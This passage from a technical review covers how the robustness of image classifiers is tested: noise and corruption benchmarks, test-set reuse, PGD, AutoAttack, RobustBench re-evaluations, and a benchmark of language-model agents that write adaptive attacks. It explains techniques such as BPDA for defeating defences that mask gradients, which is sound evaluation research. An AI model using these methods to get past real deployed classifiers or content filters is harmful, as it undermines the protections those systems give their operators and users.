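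For one panda photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which the attack found one. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024. The rate of one kind of mistake under noise may therefore be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest mistake of any kind.

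They also apply a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the error region. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors (with μ below one half), then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A classifier with a flat boundary makes the median distance to an error as large as possible. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the link for the clean images they came from rests on the measurements.

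Training a network on attacks does not always make it more robust to noise or other corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks but did not improve under noise. On the most severe contrast corruption, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. Training on noise is also not a substitute for training on attacks. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on uniform noise, its average share of correct answers under random changes of up to 0.1 rose from 61.7% to 82.3%, counting only images it first classified correctly. Its accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0%.

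In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a controlled image task with known class boundaries and close to unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay near the true boundaries, on images that people also found harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, which at first seems to contradict Ford and colleagues. But limiting the attack to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

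These results are consistent if adversarial errors resemble errors under noise but differ from errors on ordinary images. Noise and attacks both move an image away from the training data, while a new photograph from the same source remains similar to it. A poor score on noisy images can therefore be a sign that a classifier is vulnerable to attack, and the test takes little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A good score under noise is much weaker evidence of robustness, as the results for the noise-trained ResNet-18 show.

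### Methods that fit the known corruptions

Even a varied test set loses value if researchers develop methods that suit its contents. For corruptions, the main concern is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), it is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Researchers usually exclude the test corruptions from training, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this may not be enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on images made by overlaying shifted or otherwise distorted copies, without using blur as a transformation. The networks still improved on motion blur, because overlaid shifted copies look blurred. Training with colour changes did not improve performance on motion blur.

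Mintun and colleagues measured resemblance by recording how each transformation shifts the features inside a trained network, averaged over 100 images. They defined the distance from a training scheme to a corruption as the distance between the corruption and the closest of 100,000 augmentations sampled from the scheme. They used the closest rather than the average because a network can learn to handle a corruption that appears in only a small fraction of its training images. They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. This distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

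They next built a second corruption set from 30 new candidates. They kept the ten least like ImageNet-C's corruptions and chose severities that gave a network with default training about the same error on both sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 and the reduction in error compared with default training.

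| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Reduction, ImageNet-C | Reduction, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost nearly all its benefit on the new corruptions, while AugMix, which layers many simple transformations, kept more than half. The two look equally good on ImageNet-C alone. Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new set isn't simply harder. But Mintun and colleagues chose its corruptions to be unlike the old ones, so the table shows performance on unfamiliar corruptions, not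 on a typical mixture.

ImageNet-C has many images but only 15 types of corruption, which is a reason to keep some dissimilar types back for a final test. By the 3/n reasoning, even if the 15 types had been drawn at random from all those that matter, a model that handled every one could still fail on about 18% of types, at 95% confidence. The 15 types were not drawn at random. LAION-C was built because the training data of web-trained models may already include many of them.

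### What new photographs revealed about reuse

Researchers may also fit their models to a particular test set by trying many settings and keeping whichever scores best. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They gathered 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, the latter set known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test sets.

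They split the change in a model's error rate into three parts. Write $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ for its error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for its true error rates on the sources behind them:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{reuse}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{different sources}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

With 10,000 images, sampling accounts for about one point at most. To separate reuse from a difference between the sources, Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models come after more years of tuning on the old images, so if reuse were to blame, part of their lead should vanish on new ones. Instead their lead grew. On ImageNet, the fitted line was

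$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

so a five-point lead on the old set became about 5.5 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69. Rankings barely changed. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but these two had almost the same accuracy.

The more likely cause is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten Mechanical Turk workers whether each candidate image showed its class, then used the answers in different ways to select three new ImageNet test sets. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the original's approval rates, but rose by 2.1 on the set made from the ten most approved images per class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found a flaw in the matching. With so few workers, an image's measured approval rate is only an estimate. If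 the candidate pool contains many doubtful images, some will get a high rate by luck, and the new set will be harder than the original even though their average measured rates match.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that test-set reuse could have inflated all scores equally, which would leave the rankings intact. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured such inflation. They trained each network with 30 random settings and chose the best setting once on separate validation images and once on the test images. Choosing on the test images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points and left the ranking of eight networks unchanged. The unchanged ranking is weak evidence because the networks were too far apart in accuracy for tuning to reorder them. Thirty random trials are also a far milder form of reuse than a decade of researchers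 building on each other's results.

Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle show similar results. The site gives entrants a public leaderboard but bases the final ranking on hidden data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues in which the public ranking predicted the hidden one remarkably well. That study covered over a hundred competitions, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which also reviews evidence that test sets with many classes are harder to overfit.

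This reassurance can be weaker when a benchmark reports scores on several criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of test images needed for reliable reuse grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when the number of criteria is fixed, but can grow with the square root when there are only slightly more criteria. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100. The paper's attacks were on language-model benchmarks, but ImageNet-C also reports separate scores for 15 corruptions.

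The ImageNetV2 result is convincing evidence that years of test-set reuse did not produce a false ranking of models by ordinary accuracy. It does not address the finding of Mintun and colleagues, who changed the type of corruption and not just the photographs. It also does not help with worst-case errors. Recht and colleagues included an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which fell almost exactly on the same line as the other models, so the results on the new photographs did not reveal that it was more robust than the others.

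### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

A tester can also estimate how common errors are around each image, which falls between measuring average accuracy and finding the worst case. Zhang and colleagues did this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using random changes of up to 0.03. They used a measure from Robey and colleagues that tolerates a chosen share of errors per image. The middle columns count only images that the model classified correctly before the changes, and the last column counts all test images.

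| Training | At least 90% of variants correct | At least 95% | At least 99% | Accuracy after AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 97.8% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

About 300 draws without a failure are enough to support the 99% standard for one image. The ordinary network meets this standard on nine images in ten, yet the attack succeeds on all of them. To reveal errors that rare, the tester has to estimate much smaller probabilities, and plain sampling soon requires too many draws.

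Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multi-level splitting. It uses the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct score as a measure of how close a variant is to an error:

1. Draw 10,000 random variants and keep the 10% closest to an error.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by random steps, rejecting any step that takes it further from an error than the cut-off.
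3. Repeat with a stricter cut-off each time until it reaches actual errors.
4. Multiply the shares kept in each round to get the failure probability.

Splitting takes about six rounds to reach a one-in-a-million failure, since 0.1⁶ is 10⁻⁶. For a probability of 10⁻¹², plain sampling needs about 10¹⁴ draws to estimate it to within about 10%. Splitting needs twelve rounds, or about 120 million evaluations if each copy makes 1,000 moves per round.

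Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 stated properties could fail and the rest could not. Splitting found failures for all 172, including eight for which ten billion random draws per property found none. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. The estimates are reliable only if the random moves explore each level well, and CIFAR-10 needed more moves than MNIST.

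A probability can also show changes in robustness that a yes-or-no answer would miss. When Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist image changes of up to 0.1, failures also became rarer for changes of up to 0.2. For changes of up to 0.3, failures started to become more common after about 20 passes through the training data.

Such estimates are still difficult to check. *SCARCE* (2026), a newer method for estimating rare failures, uses a million random draws per MNIST image as its ground truth. If failures are rarer than one in a million, that many draws will often contain none.

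Splitting follows the model's scores, as an optimiser does, but it still weights errors by how likely random changes are to produce them. Webb and colleagues treat any probability below a chosen floor as zero, and in the MNIST training experiment that floor was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. In the flat-boundary example, noise with a length equal to the distance to the nearest error crossed the boundary once in 10^669 draws. With that floor, splitting would report zero, although an optimiser reaches the error in one step. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are when there is an effective adversary.

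## Searching for errors within a small pixel change

The most widely used searches look for errors within a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance of a test image. They build on the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which follows the gradient at the original image. A network's gradient changes from one point to the next, so recomputing it after each step can find errors that a single large step misses.

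### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients. Write $L(x, y)$ for the model's loss on image x with correct label y, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in that label. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step is

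$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ limit, it resets any pixel value that has moved by more than ε, or left the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. For an ℓ2 limit, the steps follow the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens any change longer than ε to length ε. Testers often start from a random point in the set, as the code library *Torchattacks* (2020) does, so repeated runs explore different parts of it.

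For example, suppose a grey image has two pixels, at brightness 100 and 150, with ε = 8 and α = 3. Suppose also that if the two pixels change by u and v, the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score is L = 4u + v(u − 2) − 30. The model makes an error when L is positive. The gradient of L is (4 + v, u − 2).

| Step | Change (u, v) | Pixel values | L | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 100, 150 | −30 | (4, −2) |
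| 1 | (3, −3) | 103, 147 | −21 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 0) | 106, 150 | −6 | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (9, 3), projected to (8, 3) | 108, 153 | 20 | (7, 6) |

On the third step the first pixel would reach 109, so the projection resets it to 108. The wrong label now leads by 20, so the search has found an error. A single step of size 8 would use only the gradient at the start and darken the second pixel. It would end at 108 and 142, where L is −46 and the correct label leads by more than it did on the original image. The single step changes the second pixel in the wrong direction because the right direction depends on the first pixel's value, which changes during the search.

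PGD can still stop at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher losses might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the public leaderboard RobustBench now lists a network from their paper at 44.04%. PGD's estimates have been much less accurate for many later defences.

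### AutoAttack

PGD leaves several choices to the tester, and a poor choice can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size, the usual loss function and reliance on one kind of attack. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every model.

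**APGD with cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and each move keeps part of the previous one. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. Croce and Hein compared it with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

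**Targeted APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss** deals with a weakness of cross-entropy, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct label. Let $s_k$ be the raw score, or logit, of label k, and $p_k$ its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x s_k - \nabla_x s_y\big)$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, the probabilities of all the other labels are close to zero, and so is the gradient. A developer can cause this without changing the model's answers by multiplying all its scores by a large number. Suppose the scores for three labels are 3, 1 and 0, which gives the correct label a probability of 84%. Multiplying the scores by 100 reduces the second label's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer rounds it to zero,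 and the gradient gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixels.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD barely reduced its accuracy. Simply dividing all the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD's estimate much more accurate. The DLR loss makes such repairs unnecessary:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{k\neq y} s_k - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

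where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Numerator and denominator are both differences between scores, so multiplying every score by 100 cancels out. In the example, the loss is −2/3 before and after the multiplication. It is positive only if the model makes an error.

AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one wrong label t at a time:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{s_t - s_y}{s_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{(3)} + s_{(4)}\big)}$$

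The denominator has to differ from the one above because, if t were the label in third place, the earlier denominator would make the fraction equal −1 for any nearby image and the gradient would be zero. AutoAttack runs the targeted version for nine wrong labels, which is all of them on CIFAR-10. Changing the loss seems to matter more than the automatic step size. Averaged over the 43 models, robust accuracy was 54.84% after the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% after APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% after APGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

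**FAB** searches for the smallest pixel change that causes an error, rather than the change within ε that gives the highest loss. It succeeds if the change it finds is within ε. It also targets nine wrong labels, one at a time.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image, keeping each change that brings the model closer to an error, and makes up to 5,000 queries to the model. It is a black-box attack, which needs only the model's outputs, whereas the other three are white-box attacks that use the network's internals. It mainly helps in testing models whose gradients are useless.

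AutoAttack runs the four attacks in this order, and each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones have not broken. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The *RobustBench* documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues includes a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of them correctly before any attack, 29 under ordinary PGD, and 27 under APGD with cross-entropy. APGD with the DLR loss broke one more, so robust accuracy fell from 58% under PGD to 52%. Averaging over attacks would hide some of these errors. If two attacks each broke 30% of a model's images, but different ones, the average robust accuracy would be 70%, although only 40% of the images had survived both.

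Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but two models, and more than 10 points lower for 13. Differences are smaller for networks with ordinary adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for four such ImageNet networks, and AutoAttack's are 1.6 to 4.3 points below those of 100-step PGD. A large gap between AutoAttack and PGD is therefore a reason to suspect a problem with the model's gradients.

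### Defences that hide the gradient

Researchers call this problem gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Errors still exist close to the image, but following the gradient no longer leads to them. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes both the inflated scores and two common causes of the problem: a processing step with no usable gradient, and random elements that make the gradient misleading.

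Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD makes no progress, and the model appears robust. But raising the value from 100 to 105 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112, so a change of 5 in the image becomes a change of 16 in the classifier's input. The rounding may therefore make some errors easier to cause.

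The usual way round this is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018. The attacker runs the real rounding step to get the model's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation treats the rounded output as equal to the input. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that developers already use essentially this method to train networks with heavily rounded numbers. If a defence has random elements, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, which is called Expectation over Transformation.

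Both methods are adaptive, since the tester has to know which part of the defence to replace or average over. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can't include the right adjustment for every defence someone might invent. It also has a milder form of the weakness of a fixed test set. Although it finds different images for each model, its algorithm stays the same, so developers may come to favour defences that happen to stop it.

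One warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds where white-box attacks fail, because an attacker with more information should do at least as well. Croce and colleagues describe this happening with k-winners-take-all, a CIFAR-10 defence. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%. More than ten points of the drop came from the black-box Square Attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered robust accuracy to 7.40%. On a different network with the same defence, an adaptive attack lowered it to 0.16%.

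After this, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, also compares white-box and black-box results before the main attacks start. Such checks are useful, but they detect gradient masking only if the black-box attack is strong enough to find errors that gradient-based attacks miss.

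Designing a good adaptive attack is hard even for specialists. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analyses showed to be ineffective. Some had withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers, who have little incentive to find an attack that succeeds.

### RobustBench and the MeanSparse re-evaluation

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to compare defences under the same conditions. It fixes the perturbation size at ℓ∞ = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and at ℓ∞ = 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses ℓ2 = 0.5. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, and if another attack finds more errors, it ranks the model by the resulting lower accuracy.

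A model must meet three conditions to enter:

- Its gradient with respect to the image is not zero in general.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

Developers also need a public paper and normally have to share the trained model. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often only make gradient-based attacks harder, and that no standard attack works reliably on them. They accept that excluding these defences biases the leaderboard, since a sound defence might use randomness, and some randomised defences come with certificates. The conditions seem worth accepting because they make scores roughly comparable between entries.

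They do not remove the need for adaptive attacks, as MeanSparse shows. Developers add this step to a network after adversarial training. It replaces the network's feature values that are close to their average with the average itself, to remove small variations that an attacker can exploit but that carry little information about the object. Because the step's output is constant near the average, part of the gradient vanishes there, much as it does with rounding.

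On CIFAR-100, a network with MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack, about two points more than the same network without it. When a tester ran both versions of APGD with BPDA, its robust accuracy fell to 42.25%, according to RobustBench. The table compares this entry with two CIFAR-10 entries that use MeanSparse and one that adds a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) to an existing robust network.

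| Added defence | Dataset | Original network | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The apparent gain disappears in all four cases. For the neural ODE, the better attack was to find errors on the original network and try them on the defended one. The results leave no evidence of a benefit, but they don't prove that the defences do harm, because all the figures are upper bounds and testers may have searched harder for errors in the defended networks than in the originals. The corrections of two to seven points are larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring entries.

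Papers can keep citing robustness scores after they have been corrected. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, still named a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench had already ranked that model second in April 2026, with 73.10% robust accuracy. First place went to the network that the MeanSparse model builds on, a very large ResNet variant that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

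On ImageNet, the two leading entries in May 2026 were both versions of Swin-L, a large vision transformer. MIMIR has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy, and a network by Liu and colleagues has 78.92% and 59.56%. RobustBench's standard ImageNet test uses 5,000 images, so the gap in robust accuracy is six images. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% robust accuracy for the second network under AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 images, which is within sampling error of the leaderboard's figure.

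Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has thus risen by about 30 points since the network of Mądry and colleagues, but the top entry and the latest entries on the list all date from 2024. Either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting their models, and the leaderboard doesn't show which. Even the best CIFAR-10 network fails on about 21% of the images it originally classified correctly. The leading ImageNet entry fails on 24%, at half the perturbation size.

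### Language-model agents as testers

If an AI agent could design adaptive attacks, testers could apply one to every new defence instead of waiting for a specialist to attack it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether agents can do this. They started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint site over ten years, and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defence. Manual checks left 211 with public code. Most of that code could not be made to run within a few hours, and the final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which use similar ideas in short, clean code.

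An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. It counts as having broken the defence if accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. The agents worked through four tasks:

1. Get the model to classify an image correctly through a simple interface.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Run a one-step attack, to test whether the gradient is useful.
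4. Extend it to PGD.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first task for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of 21%. Many failures at the second task came from steps without a gradient, which BPDA is designed to handle. In other cases the agent obtained a gradient that did not help the attack and never found out why. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have.

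The final 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher figures. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching-style defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching-style defences but only 13% of the real ones, so success on the teaching-style defences was a poor predictor of success on research code.

These figures are now dated, because developers have since replaced the models with much more capable ones and many of the obstacles were ordinary software problems, on which agents have improved quickly. 100% is also the wrong ceiling for the real defences, because the set includes a few adversarially trained models, and the best networks of that type keep well over half of their clean accuracy under every known attack. An agent that fails to "break" such a model may have evaluated it correctly. The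 threshold also excludes smaller corrections. For example, lowering MeanSparse's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25% would not count as a success, because half of that network's clean accuracy is about 37.6%.

### Whether small pixel changes are a realistic test

Gilmer and colleagues argued that few real attackers need to limit themselves to small pixel changes. An ℓ∞ limit also does not describe fog or an unusual camera angle. On this view, years of work on small leaderboard gains have improved performance on a problem that exists mainly in papers. Croce and colleagues concede part of this, calling robustness to small ℓp changes "necessary but not sufficient" and warning that a good score does not guarantee safety in use.

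They justify the test as simple and exact. Mądry and colleagues give the same reason for specifying the set of allowed changes before building a defence. If the loss is low everywhere in that set, no allowed attack can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. A vaguer goal, such as resisting all changes that people would not notice, provides no comparably exact claim to prove or refute.

An exact limit also makes errors easy to verify. Anyone can confirm that an altered image is within the limit by subtracting the original and checking the largest difference, and testers don't normally ask people to check the label after such a small change. An outsider with a better attack could therefore correct the MeanSparse result without a dispute over whether the new images were fair. Every evaluation that uses larger and more natural changes has to address that question.

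Reznik and colleagues provide recent evidence for the "not sufficient" half. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority view of other participants did so about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50% by design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matched each answer. The narrow range around that average does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

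The comparison with 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, is more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusually difficult for networks of this kind, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, a network can resist small pixel changes and yet classify images quite differently from people.

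Whether the test is "necessary" depends on the use. A classifier that sorts photographs of machine parts in a closed factory may never be attacked, so its owner could reasonably prefer higher clean accuracy. The requirement is much easier to defend for a content filter, because users can edit every pixel of what they upload.

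## How close a search comes to the true worst case

If a search finds a misclassified image inside the perturbation set, the classifier has failed, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier once on that image. If the search finds nothing, either no error exists or the search missed it. Stronger attacks can lower a model's measured robust accuracy, but only a matching lower bound on the worst-case accuracy can show that the two are equal.

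### Bounds from both sides

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a tester has such a proof. For the same model, images and perturbation set,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}.$$

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for a CIFAR-10 network that was trained to be easy to certify and has a clean accuracy of 85.37%. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, a verification program with 1,000 seconds per image proved 60.28% of the test images safe, found errors for 10.76% that the network had originally classified correctly, and ran out of time on 14.33%. The worst-case accuracy is therefore between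 60.28% and 74.61%. For a narrower network of the same design, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. The ranges overlap, so even this much computation doesn't show which network is more robust.

### Minimum-norm attacks and robustness curves

Both bounds apply to one perturbation size. To see how a model behaves at other sizes, testers can use a minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. *AttackBench* (2024) contrasts these attacks with fixed-budget attacks like PGD.

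Let $d(x_i)$ be the size of the smallest successful change the attack finds for test image $x_i$, or 0 if the model already misclassifies the image. Robust accuracy at every ε then follows from a single run:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

The attack may miss a smaller change, so $d(x_i)$ is never below the true distance, and the curve never falls below the true one.

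Two models' curves of robust accuracy against ε can cross. Suppose the nearest errors for four images are at distances 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for model A, and at 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.2 for model B. At ε = 0.3, robust accuracy is 100% for A and 50% for B. At ε = 0.8, it is 0% for A and still 50% for B. The median distance, a common summary for minimum-norm attacks, is 0.55 for both.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that the ranking of some published defences depends on the size of the allowed change. Under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At larger sizes, the second network has the higher robust accuracy.

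### The attack frontier

Different minimum-norm attacks do best on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest successful change found for each image. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest estimate of robustness that the pool can produce.

The Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which comes from *AttackBench*, scores an attack by how close its curve comes to the frontier. Let $\varepsilon_{\min}$ be the size at which the frontier reaches zero, and let $A_a$ and $A^*$ be the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier up to that size. Then

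$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A^*}.$$

A score of 1 means that the attack matches the frontier everywhere, but an attack can score close to 1 and still overestimate robustness substantially. Suppose clean accuracy ρ(0) is 80%, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 2, the frontier's area is 0.4 and the attack's is 0.5. The AOI is 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92. The area under a curve is the average distance to the errors found (capped at $\varepsilon_{\min}$), so the attack's average distance is 25% larger than the frontier's.

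Running the whole pool on every new model would be expensive. The pool has seven attack algorithms, most of which can also start from several random points or aim at each of nine wrong labels. Each run lasts up to 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Scionis and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to choose a cheaper combination:

1. Start with no attacks.
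2. Consider raising the allowance of each attack to any higher multiple of 100 queries, up to 1,000.
3. Divide the resulting gain in AOI, averaged over a group of training models, by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio, and repeat until the total budget runs out or nothing helps.

Greedy selection doesn't guarantee the best combination, but each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so a tester can stop after 4,000 queries and later extend the same run to 8,000 or 12,000.

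Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 models to choose the combinations and the other 13 to test them. The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on those 13. For ℓ∞, the standard ε is RobustBench's.

| Held-out models, 12,000 queries | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOI at least equal to AutoAttack's | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
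| At least as strong as AutoAttack at the standard ε | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

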